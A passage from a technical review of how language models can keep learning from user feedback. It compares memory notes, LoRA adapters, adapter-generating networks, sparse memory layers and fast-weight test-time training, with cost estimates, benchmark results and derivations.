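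| Agent | No memory | Told only whether it succeeded | Given corrections after failures | Using the other agent's finished store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Mistral's success rate was about 1.6 times the baseline with one bit of feedback per conversation and 2.6 times with corrections. The 95% confidence intervals for these gains were 0.8 to 7.2 and 5.7 to 15.7 percentage points, respectively. Each agent also benefited from the store the other had built using corrections. Mistral did better with Sonnet's rules than with its own because Sonnet had solved many more tasks while building its store.

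All four trials used the same 97 tasks, which makes the results look more general than they are. The first trial covered every task before any was repeated, so its later tasks could already draw on rules from dozens of others. Even so, Mistral with corrections solved only nine tasks in that trial, compared with six without memory, a difference small enough to be chance. By the fourth trial, it solved 23 with corrections. The rules clearly helped on repeated tasks, but there is little sign that they helped on different ones.

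Tablan and colleagues argue that the store did more than save answers, because the simulated customers varied their conversations and a different model could use the rules. But that model faced the same 97 tasks, so the result shows only that another model can use the rules, not that they help with new tasks. The store could still help a bank a lot if its customers keep raising the same problems. Independent replication would be valuable because Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company, which sells Spark, and ran each condition only once.

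Results on new tasks are less encouraging. Li and colleagues gave two simple search methods and four specialised memory systems the training conversations from MemoryBench, then tested them on held-out requests. Qwen3-8B averaged 49.17 without memory, 48.83 and 48.95 with the search methods, and between 43.01 and 47.46 with the specialised systems. With Ministral3-14B, all six methods also scored below the model without memory. An old conversation about a different task takes up space in the model's input and may distract it.

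### The cost of an adapter for each user

An adapter takes up no room in the input, but the system must train, store and load it. Take Qwen3-8B, whose weights occupy about 16.4 gigabytes at two bytes each. It has 36 layers, each with seven large matrices. LoRA on all seven adds 75,776 numbers per layer for each unit of rank, so a rank-8 adapter contains

36 × 75,776 × 8 ≈ 21.8 million numbers,

or 44 megabytes. A million users would need 44 terabytes, compared with 16,400 terabytes for a million full copies of the model. A thousand short notes would take up less than a megabyte per user.

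Serving many users at once is harder, because adding the adapter BA to the main weights W creates a copy that serves only one user. The server therefore keeps W separate, multiplies it by everyone's inputs together, and adds each user's own BA term. This adds less than 0.3% to the arithmetic, but the processor also has to read every adapter from its memory. To produce the next token for 32 users, it reads the 16.4 gigabytes of main weights once and 1.4 gigabytes of adapters, or about 9% more data. At rank 64, each adapter is 349 megabytes, and the 32 together add 11.2 gigabytes, or 68%. Personal adapters therefore need a low rank, but a shared adapter can have a higher one because the server reads it once for everybody or merges it into W.

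Separate training also takes a lot of computing. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a network that generates adapters. For a user with 20,000 tokens of history, retraining a personal adapter took over 100 times as much computing as the network's update.

Their results also show that a personal adapter isn't always better than a shared one. On classification tasks such as predicting how someone would tag a film, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 60.9% accuracy with one shared adapter and 64.8% with a separate adapter for each user. For users who differed most from those in the training data, the shared adapter did slightly better, 60.5% to 59.6%. On text generation the two were almost equal. These adapters learned from what people had written and chosen in the past, so the comparison shows how well an adapter can capture a person's habits but doesn't test whether it can learn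 from complaints.

An adapter shared by a group, such as the staff of one company, has more feedback to learn from than a personal adapter and keeps the company's terminology out of other customers' responses. But one employee's dislike of bullet points would still affect the responses colleagues get.

### SLIFT: separate adapters for requirements and refinements

Li and colleagues' SLIFT has two shared adapters that learn from Fixes and Specs. It defines these categories using V(x), the set of answers that fully satisfy the request x. A point in the user's message is a Fix if every answer in V(x) satisfies it, a Spec if only some do, and Null otherwise.

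The first adapter, the Generalist, learns the Fixes. Let p_H be the frozen original model's probabilities for the next token when it can see the Fixes, p_B its probabilities when it can't, and p_G the Generalist's probabilities, also without the Fixes. Training minimises

L = average of [KL(p_G‖p_H) + λKL(p_G‖p_B)]

over the tokens of the logged answer, with λ = 0.5. The first term pulls the Generalist towards what the model would say if it knew the requirement. The second keeps it near the original behaviour.

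Where p_H and p_B differ, the lowest loss comes from a weighted geometric average, with p_G proportional to

p_H^(1/(1+λ)) × p_B^(λ/(1+λ)).

Suppose the original model, after the word YES, stops with probability 0.3 and otherwise writes a comma. Given the Fix, it stops with probability 0.9. With λ = 0.5, the exponents are 2/3 and 1/3, and the ideal Generalist stops with probability 0.77. The penalty therefore weakens the lesson somewhat even when it is right.

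The second adapter, the Specialist, learns from the Specs. The frozen Generalist answers each training request, and the original model then uses this answer and the user's Specs to write a training target. The target is APPLY with a short instruction if the answer is missing a suitable refinement, and KEEP otherwise. The Specialist learns to predict the target from only the request and answer, through ordinary next-token training with equal numbers of KEEP and APPLY examples.

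In use, KEEP leaves the Generalist's answer unchanged, while APPLY makes the Generalist revise it once. In one example, the Generalist wrote an adequate email to a manager, and the Specialist suggested a shorter opening and bullets for two of the questions. The Specialist changed at most 18% of the answers on any test.

SLIFT clearly led on MemoryBench, where the feedback was simulated. Li and colleagues also trained it on 15,000 real interactions from WildFB. The table compares the results with those of self-distillation on users' whole messages.

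| Model and training | IFEval (obeying instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 82.55 | 44.51 | 62.32 |
| Self-distillation | 79.82 | 41.76 | 60.47 |
| Generalist only | 84.40 | 47.02 | 62.15 |
| Both adapters | 86.44 | 47.68 | 62.15 |
| Ministral3-14B, before training | 65.92 | 63.83 | 52.31 |
| Self-distillation | 63.51 | 60.76 | 50.47 |
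| Generalist only | 67.28 | 64.27 | 52.20 |
| Both adapters | 69.71 | 66.35 | 52.20 |

The gains are modest but consistent, with almost no loss of knowledge. The self-distillation scores are lower than those Kleine Buening and colleagues reported for the same kind of method, possibly because the two studies used different conversations.

Without the KEEP examples, SLIFT's IFEval score fell to 72.18 for Qwen and 57.63 for Ministral, well below the untrained models, probably because needless revisions broke instructions that the first answer had followed. Classifying points without looking at the original request lowered Ministral's MemoryBench average from 53.22 to 50.74. With Qwen, putting Fixes and Specs in one adapter scored slightly higher than discarding the Specs (52.28 compared with 51.88), but with Ministral it scored slightly lower. Applying Specs only where they fit scored higher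 than either option with both models.

The classification is also imperfect. Another language model checked samples of the real feedback and agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels. The Specialist has no information about who is asking, so it can't account for a user being vegan unless the request mentions it. A lasting personal preference therefore still needs a note or a personal adapter.

### Networks that generate adapters

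A hypernetwork, which outputs another network's weights, can produce an adapter in one pass, whereas ordinary training takes many gradient steps. Text-to-LoRA (2025) generates an adapter from a description of a task, and Doc-to-LoRA (2026) generates one from a longer text, such as a document. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a related method, *SHINE*, as reading the document through special memory tokens.

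Developers train such a generator in advance on many texts. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, a frozen model encodes a text, the generator turns the encoding into an adapter, and the same model uses the adapter to answer a question without seeing the text. During training, errors in the answers change only the generator. *SHINE* (2026) presents this approach as a way to avoid both repeated fine-tuning and the limited length of a model's input. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes a generator that runs on a user's own device and produces a personal adapter, after which the user can delete the generator to save space.

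*vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a generator can learn to make adapters that change behaviour in response to feedback, rather than adapters that store facts from a document. The agent, Qwen3-4B, attempted household tasks in a text-based simulation and purchases in WebShop, with up to ten tries at each task. After each failure, a supervisor model wrote a diagnosis and a reusable piece of advice. The generator turned the instructions, some worked examples and the recent feedback into a rank-8 adapter, which replaced the previous one before the next try.

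To train the generator, Wen and colleagues first collected successful attempts by an agent that could read such feedback in its input. They then gave the feedback to the generator instead of the agent, and trained the generator to produce adapters that led the agent to take the same actions. With the original Doc-to-LoRA generator, which lacked this training, the agent's success rate was close to zero.

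With Qwen3-4B as its own supervisor, the adapters raised success on the household tasks to 92.7%, compared with 78.8% when the agent read similar feedback in its input. On WebShop the figures were 49.0% and 30.8%. Training on successful attempts could explain part of that lead, but an agent that had ordinary supervised training and then read the feedback reached only 83.1% on the household tasks.

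Lessons from separate tasks also combined to some extent. Wen and colleagues merged the adapters from one set of tasks into a single adapter and tested it on another set. It did better than their usual system's first attempt, which suggests that some of the advice was general.

Researchers have tested an adapter generator on feedback, but the feedback came from a model that could see the whole failed attempt and an example of a similar task done correctly. A person who writes "that's not what I meant" gives the generator much less information.

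Xie and colleagues adapted the idea to users whose preferences change. Their generator keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of each user. When new interactions arrive, it blends the old summary with a standard starting point, processes the interactions, and outputs a new adapter. Storage stays at 8.7 megabytes per user regardless of how long the history grows. In a partly synthetic test with film preferences, the generator followed every revised preference and kept 99.7% of those that hadn't changed.

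Personal adapters may differ little from one user to another, however. Xie and colleagues compared the adapters that an earlier generator had made for different users and found an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Their own generator's adapters averaged 0.572. A developer can check for this by giving one user another user's adapter and measuring whether the answers get worse.

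### Moving lessons from text into weights

A system can also start by keeping notes and train on them later. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a model plays simple grid games without knowing the rules. After each game, it writes lessons based on the game's text messages and adds them to a list.

The system then trains the model to play as if it could still read the list. In each training example, the model sees a position x and writes its own response y without the notes. A frozen copy of the model sees the same position together with the notes e. Training reduces

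KL(π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π₀(· | e, x, y₍<ₜ₎)),

averaged over the tokens of the response, where π₀ is the frozen copy. This resembles the hindsight policy, except that the frozen model sees lessons from many games instead of one user's reaction. The updated model then plays more games and the cycle repeats.

On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target, Qwen3-4B succeeded 7.5% of the time without notes and 18.2% with notes in its input. After one round of training, it succeeded 21.4% of the time and no longer needed the notes. Raw records of the games were much less useful, giving 10.9% in the input and 7.8% after training. The benefit of reading the notes levelled off as the list grew, and training let the model start again with an empty list.

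Notes from a stronger model sometimes helped less than a model's own. On Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached 31.1% after training on its own notes but 22.7% with notes from Qwen3-4B. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment, the weaker model gained more from the stronger one's notes. Their notes contained verified actions, whereas the Frozen Lake notes were a model's guesses about strategy, which a smaller model may be unable to carry out.

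The guesses could also be wrong. In Dong and colleagues' Sokoban examples, the notes describe the box as an obstacle and the player's task as walking to the target. Anyone who knows the game can spot that mistake in the text, but it is much harder to find once training has put it into the weights.

No people gave feedback in these experiments. Each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 game samples, so the method is better suited to lessons shared by many users than to one person's preferences.

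### Choosing where to keep a lesson

| | Memory store | Trained adapter | Adapter generated from notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap to update, but every request includes extra text | Expensive to update, but cheap to use at low rank | Expensive to build the generator, then cheap to update |
| Inspection | People can read the notes. | People have to test the model's behaviour. | People can read the notes but must test their effect. |
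| Deletion | Delete the note and anything derived from it. | Discard the adapter or retrain it without the lesson. | Delete the note and generate a new adapter. |
| Context length | Notes compete for space with the user's request. | No space needed | No space needed by the model that answers |
| Generalisation | Strong when a situation recurs, weak so far on new tasks | Can reach new tasks, including ones where it shouldn't apply | Promising on simulated tasks, but untested on people's reactions to answers |

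Deleting a note is simple only if the store records where each note came from. Spark, for instance, can derive a new rule from several old ones, so part of a deleted lesson may survive in another note. Xie and colleagues' generator has a similar problem, because each user's numerical summary combines all the interactions it was built from. To remove one interaction completely, the system would have to rebuild the summary from the remaining history.

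An adapter can take less computing than stored notes if it is used for enough requests. Suppose that five notes add 300 tokens to each request, and that training an adapter on the same lessons means processing 100,000 tokens. Training with LoRA takes about twice as much computing per token as reading, so training the adapter takes as much as reading 200,000 tokens of notes. The adapter would start to save computing after about 670 requests, or just over a month for someone who makes 20 requests a day. This rough estimate leaves out testing each new adapter, which could take more computing than training it. The break-even point would also come later if the server reuses its processing of unchanged notes.

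A note is therefore the sensible default when adapting to one user. It takes effect at once, the user can correct it, and Wang and colleagues' memory baseline adapted to individual users about as quickly as separately trained models did. A personal adapter makes sense when a preference affects most of the user's requests, has stayed the same for weeks, and is hard to put into words, such as a writing style. Facts the user may want deleted should stay in notes.

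A lesson belongs in a shared adapter only if it is a Fix, many users have independently supported it, and it improves answers to held-out requests without making unrelated answers worse. The system should keep the original notes after training so an engineer who finds a bad lesson can remove it and retrain the adapter.

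## Layers designed to be rewritten during use

Some researchers build layers whose weights are meant to change after release, whereas LoRA adds trainable weights to a model designed to stay fixed. A memory layer holds a large table of trainable entries, and each update changes only a few of them. A layer with fast weights updates its own weights by a built-in rule while the model reads its input. Researchers designed both to absorb facts or long texts, so using them to learn from users' reactions takes extra work.

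### Memory layers and their lookup

Each block of a transformer, the standard kind of language model, combines information from earlier tokens in an attention part, then processes each token separately in a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part uses all its weights on every token, so changing any of them can affect any output. A memory layer is a table of slots that replaces the feed-forward part or sits beside it. Slot i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when the slot is relevant, and a value vector vᵢ, which the slot adds to the output.

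The layer turns its representation of the current token into a query q and scores each slot by the product q·kᵢ. It keeps only the highest-scoring slots, the top-k choice, and converts their scores into weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σ exp(q·kⱼ), output = Σ pᵢvᵢ.

If three slots are kept with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A further step scales the result according to the input. Comparing the query with a million keys would be slow, so the layer builds its keys from two lists of about 1,000 half-keys. It compares one half of the query with the first list and the other half with the second, which takes about 2,000 comparisons, and the highest-scoring combinations identify the slots.

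In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues put such a table into the middle of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The table had about a million slots, and the model read at most 128 of them for each token.

### Choosing which slots to change

Reading few slots does not by itself prevent forgetting. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that a batch of text had read, the model still lost earlier abilities, probably because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore looked for slots that the new text uses heavily and other text rarely uses. Search engines have a similar problem in finding the words that characterise a document, and a common solution is a score called TF-IDF. For slots, it is

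score(i) = [c(i) / Σ c(j)] × ln[(B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)],

where c(i) counts how often the current batch reads slot i, B is the number of background batches, and b(i) is the number of those that read slot i at least once. The background was 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, standing in for what the model should keep.

Suppose one slot receives 4% of the batch's accesses and appears in 5 background batches. Its score is 0.04 × ln(1,001/6), or about 0.20. Another slot receives 6% of the accesses but appears in 990 background batches, so its score is 0.06 × ln(1,001/991), or about 0.0006. The second slot receives more accesses, but almost all text uses it, so changing it would be risky. Training then changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main experiment). The method ranks the slots again for each batch, so it doesn't need markers showing where one task ends and the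 next begins.

In that experiment, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. For each fact, it immediately took a gradient step on a batch of paraphrases. Lin and colleagues then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions it had not been trained on. Its score fell by 89% after full finetuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory finetuning, although it had learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

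These percentages describe falls from a low starting score. The ordinary model scored about 0.14 out of 1 in runs whose learning rate was too small to teach it anything, so a fall of 89% leaves about 0.015 and a fall of 71% leaves about 0.04. The memory model also had a table of roughly a billion numbers and knew more facts before the experiment began. The methods used different optimisers, but sparse memory still forgot less when they all used the same one. Lin and colleagues also tried many ranks and learning rates for LoRA, and no setting matched sparse memory on both learning and retention. The advantage therefore looks real for small models learning trivia.

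A second test used 1,824 passages from documents that answer 100 factual questions. With more varied text to learn from, LoRA and full finetuning matched sparse memory's score on those questions but again forgot more.

Learning a single fact took very few slots. For a question about how long a swimmer had been banned, the question and all its paraphrases shared 477 slots, but training 25 was enough for a correct answer. The slots that mattered often lined up with names in the text. This suggests the method is more promising for a user who corrects a wrong date than for one who wants shorter answers, because a preference for shorter answers has no name attached and may depend on the general-purpose slots that the score is designed to avoid. Lin and colleagues mention learning from a user's message as a motivation and learning from feedback as a later goal, but they tested only facts and documents.

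### Adding memory to an existing model

Few teams have the resources to pretrain a model just to give it a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) replaces three feed-forward parts of Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct with untrained memory layers, trains the new layers on general instructions until the model writes coherently again, and then begins sparse finetuning. The paper reports less forgetting than with full finetuning, but gives the results only as curves and names different training datasets in different places.

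The same four researchers soon ran a clearer test. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, taught the same model from 60,000 medical exam questions with four options each. They ranked slots by either TF-IDF or a score based on KL divergence,

score(i) = p(i) ln[p(i) / p₀(i)],

where p(i) is the slot's share of accesses in the batch and p₀(i) its share in background text. A slot with 4% of the batch's accesses and 0.01% of the background's scores 0.24, and one with 6% and 5% scores 0.01. TF-IDF counts how many background batches touch a slot, while this score also takes account of how heavily they use it.

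| Training method | Medical questions (% correct) | Perplexity on general text (lower is better) | Trivia (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Memory replacing the feed-forward part (KL score) | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Memory beside the feed-forward part (KL score) | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

Discarding the original feed-forward parts did lasting damage to the model's text prediction, as measured by perplexity, while adding memory beside them did almost none. But LoRA gained 4.6 points on the medical questions and sparse memory only 2.5. The choice of score also mattered, because with TF-IDF the additive memory learned almost nothing, reaching 34.6%, unless training could also adjust how strongly the memory contributed.

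Gupta and colleagues tested LoRA at only one rank and one learning rate, so their experiment can't rule out that a gentler LoRA would have gained the same 2.5 points and forgotten just as little. Memory also takes more resources to run. The additive version made the model about 10.5% larger, whereas a merged LoRA doesn't increase its size.

### GRACE, an earlier lookup method

GRACE, which Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced in 2023, also corrects a model through lookup, but it adds entries as corrections arrive. It attaches a list of entries to one layer of a frozen model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the layer's representation of an input that the model got wrong. The value is trained on the right answer, and it replaces the layer's output whenever a later input lands within the radius of the key. For all other inputs, the layer behaves as before. If a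 new correction lands close to an old one and agrees with it, GRACE widens the old radius. If the two conflict, GRACE shrinks the old radius and adds a separate entry.

For the user who asked whether water is wet, an entry could produce the bare YES, and a question about mushrooms would probably be too far away to trigger it. With a small radius, the next yes-or-no question might also be too far away, and the user would have to complain again. Sparse memory has no explicit radius. An edit affects any input that reads the same slots, which makes generalisation easier but the limits of the edit harder to see.

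### How a layer can train itself while reading

Fast weights change whenever the model processes input, whereas GRACE and sparse memory change only when a training program runs. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) defines fast weights as weights that an inner loop updates on each sequence, during both training and use. The slow weights change during training and then stay fixed.

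Suppose that a layer with weight matrix W should return the vector v when it receives the vector k. Its error is Wk − v, and a natural loss is

ℓ(W) = ½‖Wk − v‖².

A small change Δ to the weights changes the loss by approximately Σ (∇ℓ)ᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ. Among all changes of the same size, the one pointing directly against the gradient lowers this sum most. Setting Δ = −η∇ℓ gives

W ← W − η∇ℓ(W).

To find the gradient, differentiate the loss with respect to the weight in row i and column j. The result is (Wk − v)ᵢkⱼ, so the update becomes

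W ← W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ.

If k has length 1, the new error is (1 − η) times the old one, so with η = 0.5 each update halves it. For another input q, the update moves the output by −η(Wk − v)(k·q), so the output stays the same if q has no overlap with k and moves 60% as far as k's output if the overlap is 0.6. This overlap lets the layer generalise, but it also lets a new association disturb an old one.

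*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes test-time training (TTT) layers, which compute v themselves, so nobody has to supply it. One set of slow weights computes k from a token, another computes v from the same token, and a third computes the query the layer uses to read its memory. Before release, ordinary next-token training adjusts these slow weights by backpropagating through the inner updates, so they learn which associations are worth storing.

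Attention keeps a record of every earlier token, so each new token takes longer to process. A TTT layer instead compresses the text into W, which stays the same size. Sun and colleagues built models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which kept predicting text better as the context grew to 32,000 tokens. Mamba, which also has a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000. Updating W after every token is slow on modern chips, so the team computed the gradients for 16 tokens at a time.

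### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, treat the size of the gradient as a measure of surprise, since text that the memory already predicts produces only a small update. The token after a surprising one may matter just as much but surprise the memory less. Titans therefore carries some of the surprise forward:

Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ − bₜ∇ℓₜ, Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ.

Here M is the memory, aₜ controls how quickly old surprise fades, and bₜ controls how much the new token counts. Both aₜ and bₜ depend on the text. If aₜ stays at 0.5 and a surprising token moves the memory by 0.1, the memory then moves by another 0.05, then 0.025, and so on, towards a total of 0.2, even if the next tokens produce no gradient. A separate decay gradually removes old content to make room for new content.

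The full model combines this memory with attention over a limited window and a set of learned vectors that stay fixed during use. Behrouz and colleagues report that it can find details in texts of more than two million tokens.

Titans was first published without code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) wrote their own version for *Titans Revisited*. The memory consistently helped. In predicting which film a person would watch next, it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, though a standard recommendation model scored slightly higher. But one experiment is discouraging for learning during deployment. The researchers froze the rest of the network and updated only the memory on news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training made it worse. They suggest that the frozen layers may be unable to use a memory that keeps changing.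 The models were small and correctly predicted under 6% of missing words, so a larger one might behave differently.

### Nested Learning and Hope

A standard transformer has two extreme speeds of change. Attention takes account of each new token at once, while the feed-forward weights never change in use. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, fill the gap with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. Block j collects gradients for Cⱼ tokens and then takes one combined step:

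wⱼ ← wⱼ − Σ ηₜgₜ, summed over the last Cⱼ tokens.

In a conversation of 16,384 tokens, a block with C = 512 changes 32 times and a block with C = 8,192 changes twice. The first block adapts faster but also overwrites what it has learned sooner. A slower block may still hold what it loses.

Their model, Hope, places this chain after a modified Titans memory that generates its own learning rates and targets. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training, Hope averaged 58.0% on eight tests of language and common sense, compared with 56.8% for Titans, 55.6% for TTT layers and 53.4% for a transformer. Hope was much weaker than a transformer at recalling exact details, which matters for user feedback because an instruction such as "YES or NO only" is an exact detail. When a model had to find one of many similar entries in a text of 16,000 tokens, a transformer succeeded 61.4% of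 the time, Hope 14.8% and Titans 8.2%. A version of Hope that keeps full attention scored 60.8%.

The chain can also start from an existing model. Behrouz and colleagues turned the feed-forward parts of Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters into blocks that update at different rates, then trained them on 15 billion more tokens. These models learned new categories of text in sequence more accurately than Llama models that were given the same extra training but relied on their context alone. In another test, models had to learn two unfamiliar languages from their input and translate them into English. The model that relied on context did reasonably well with one language at a time but lost most of this ability when it learned them in turn. A Hope model with three extra memory levels nearly matched the single-language results.

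### Fast weights in ordinary transformers

The main development of 2026 is *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues), which needs no new layers because it uses the last matrix of the existing feed-forward part as fast weights. The original TTT layers learn to reconstruct the current token, which does little to help predict the next one. Feng and colleagues instead store information about the tokens that follow, so that when a phrase comes up again, the layer makes its earlier continuation more likely. The method processes 512 to 1,024 tokens before each update, which suits modern chips.

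Two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base received the same extra training, about 35 billion tokens, but only one had fast weights added. On RULER, a set of tests for finding and combining information in long texts, fast weights raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens the score fell slightly, from 96.6% to 96.1%. At 64,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.1 points and Qwen3-14B 2.7. The gains are modest, but these models are roughly 3 to 11 times the size of the largest in the earlier TTT experiments.

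Two later papers refine the update. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) stores the model's own internal state at the next position, instead of a separately learned target, as the model reads the prompt. *Select-TTT* (2026) updates selectively, depending on the query. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts Hope to image models and keeps its memories, which change within a context.

### Approval is missing from the loss

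All these fast-weight layers are limited in learning from people because their built-in loss ℓ measures how well they reconstruct or predict their input. When a user writes "I said YES or NO only", the layer may store which words followed which, but nothing in ℓ marks the previous answer as bad. The layer also processes the model's own answer, so it stores the faulty sentence by the same rule as the complaint. Surprise doesn't reliably identify corrections either, because an angry correction and an unusual place name can both produce large gradients.

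Like any chat model, a model with such layers can respond to a complaint in its context, but the rule that changes its fast weights does not itself make the answers people approve of more likely.

*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) comes closer to learning from rewards. It trains fast-weight models by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how well a generated continuation matches the real text of a document. To learn from users, the method would need to replace this reward with a judge's score.

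The change is simpler for sparse memory because the choice of slots doesn't depend on the loss. A developer could compute the gradient from a user's reaction, for instance by comparing the model's probabilities with its hindsight policy, and apply it only to the selected slots. It isn't yet known whether TF-IDF would select useful slots for a lesson about style.

### A fast-weight rule that learns preferences

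*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts preferences into the fast-weight rule. Its method, P-TTT, works in a reward model and learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one of which the user preferred.

Let k⁺ be the representation at the end of the preferred answer, k⁻ the one at the end of the rejected answer, and v a vector derived from the part of the model that computes the reward. The loss is

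ℓ(W) = (Wk⁻)·v − (Wk⁺)·v.

It falls when the preferred answer's output points further along v than the rejected answer's. Its gradient is −v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ, so the update is

W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Suppose a user preferred a short answer to a long one, and a new answer overlaps 0.8 with the short answer and 0.3 with the long one. The new answer's output moves by 0.5η along v, which should raise its score. If the user had preferred the long answer, the output would move by the same amount in the opposite direction.

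Models that only read a user's past choices are surprisingly insensitive to them. Wang and colleagues swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in the input, so that the labels described a user with opposite tastes. These models changed only 14% of the predictions they had originally got right, while P-TTT changed 78%.

On three test sets, a P-TTT model with 0.5 billion parameters identified the preferred answer 75.4%, 64.0% and 61.3% of the time. When the same model instead read past choices in its input, it scored 53.3%, 60.5% and 51.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Replacing P-TTT's preference loss with the next-token loss from In-Place TTT lowered its accuracy to 50.1%, 58.2% and about 50%. The gain therefore depended on a loss that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, as well as on fast weights.

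These users were artificial. Two of the test sets define users by which aspects of quality they value, and the third simulates them with combinations of reward models. The users also compared answers explicitly, while a live user normally sees only one. A deployed system could create pairs as Jin and colleagues did, by treating a revision that follows a complaint as better than the original. It would then need a judge to reject bad pairs, and a way for the personalised reward model to influence what the chatbot writes. The simplest way is to generate several answers and show the one with the highest score.

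### Do the changes outlast a session?

Changes to a memory layer are ordinary changes to stored weights, so they last until later training overwrites them or an engineer restores an older checkpoint. Storing them separately for each user is possible but can take a lot of space. In Lin and colleagues' model, 500 changed slots of 1,024 numbers take up about 1 megabyte at two bytes per number. If every lesson changed a different set of 500 slots, 44 lessons would need about as much space as a rank-8 adapter for the much larger Qwen3-8B.

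Fast weights normally last only as long as the text that produced them. Feng and colleagues reset them at the end of every document so that information from one text can't leak into another. Behrouz and colleagues regard test-time training as a form of in-context learning, in which what the model learns disappears with the context. Hope's slower blocks could in principle retain what they learn for later sessions, but its published tests of sequential learning measure retention only within a long input.

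Saving the fast weights would be easy, but each matrix that In-Place TTT changes in Qwen3-4B takes up about 50 megabytes, so storage would quickly add up across several layers and many users. A more serious problem is that the saved matrices would contain traces of everything the model had processed, including its own mistakes and any private documents. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which frequent updates adapt the model faster but risk fitting it to short-lived signals. A system that saved its updates would need a separate component to decide which ones to keep.

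P-TTT is much easier to save. Every comparison writes along the same vector v, so a user's whole history adds up to

W = W₀ + ηv Σ (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

The service needs to store only one accumulated vector for each adapted layer. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, that vector has 4,864 numbers and takes up less than 10 kilobytes. An engineer can also subtract a comparison's contribution later if it was saved. But the plain sum gives old and new choices equal weight. If a user chose long answers 20 times and then short answers 5 times in similar comparisons, the model would still tend towards long ones. A decay like the one in Titans might fix this, but Wang and colleagues leave changing preferences to later work.

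### New architectures or adapters?

The best argument for new layers is that developers can train the whole network to handle its own updates, which ordinary training does not do. Unlike LoRA, sparse memory limits each change to a few slots in a table that can hold far more facts than a small adapter. Fast weights need no separate training run. P-TTT scored answers 6 to 10 times as fast as a system that finetuned the model for each user, because it computes the update directly from a formula as it processes the input.

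Defenders of adapters can answer that user feedback rarely requires so much capacity, since most lessons are short and many concern manner more than facts. LoRA's 71% drop also came from a harsh test, in which each training step used paraphrases of a single fact and nothing kept the model close to its earlier behaviour. Li and colleagues' Generalist adapter, which learned from real feedback with a penalty for drifting, kept almost all of the model's general knowledge. Much of the forgetting may therefore depend on the training method, and remedies such as replay also work with adapters.

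The distinction is also not sharp. P-TTT changes each matrix by the product of a column and a row, so the change is a rank-1 LoRA that the model computes for itself in one pass. Both P-TTT and In-Place TTT run in an ordinary transformer, with no unusual layers. Their new parts are the rule that computes the change and the prior training that teaches the model to use it. Methods that generate adapters from written feedback have the same goal.

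To decide whether sparse memory is better than LoRA, one could train a memory layer and a well-tuned LoRA on the same real corrections, stop each once it had learned the same amount, and compare what each had forgotten. Existing results are mixed. Sparse memory did better in a model pretrained with its memory table, but LoRA learned more in a model that had the table added after pretraining. A team that serves an existing model should therefore begin with notes and adapters. A memory layer is worth considering for a team that pretrains its own model and expects a long stream of factual corrections that apply to all users.

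## Preventing forgetting and keeping the ability to learn

A model can forget a lesson it learned correctly, because later lessons change the same weights. To prevent this, developers can penalise changes to important weights, retrain the model on old examples, keep each update small, or train the model on its own answers. These remedies can slow new learning, and some preserve preferences the user has since dropped.

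### Why one lesson can damage another

Let g_old be the gradient of the loss on an old lesson, and g_new the gradient on a new one. A small training step on the new lesson, with learning rate η, changes the old loss by about

−η(g_old · g_new).

The inner product g_old · g_new multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Training on the new lesson improves performance on the old one if the sum is positive and worsens it if the sum is negative.

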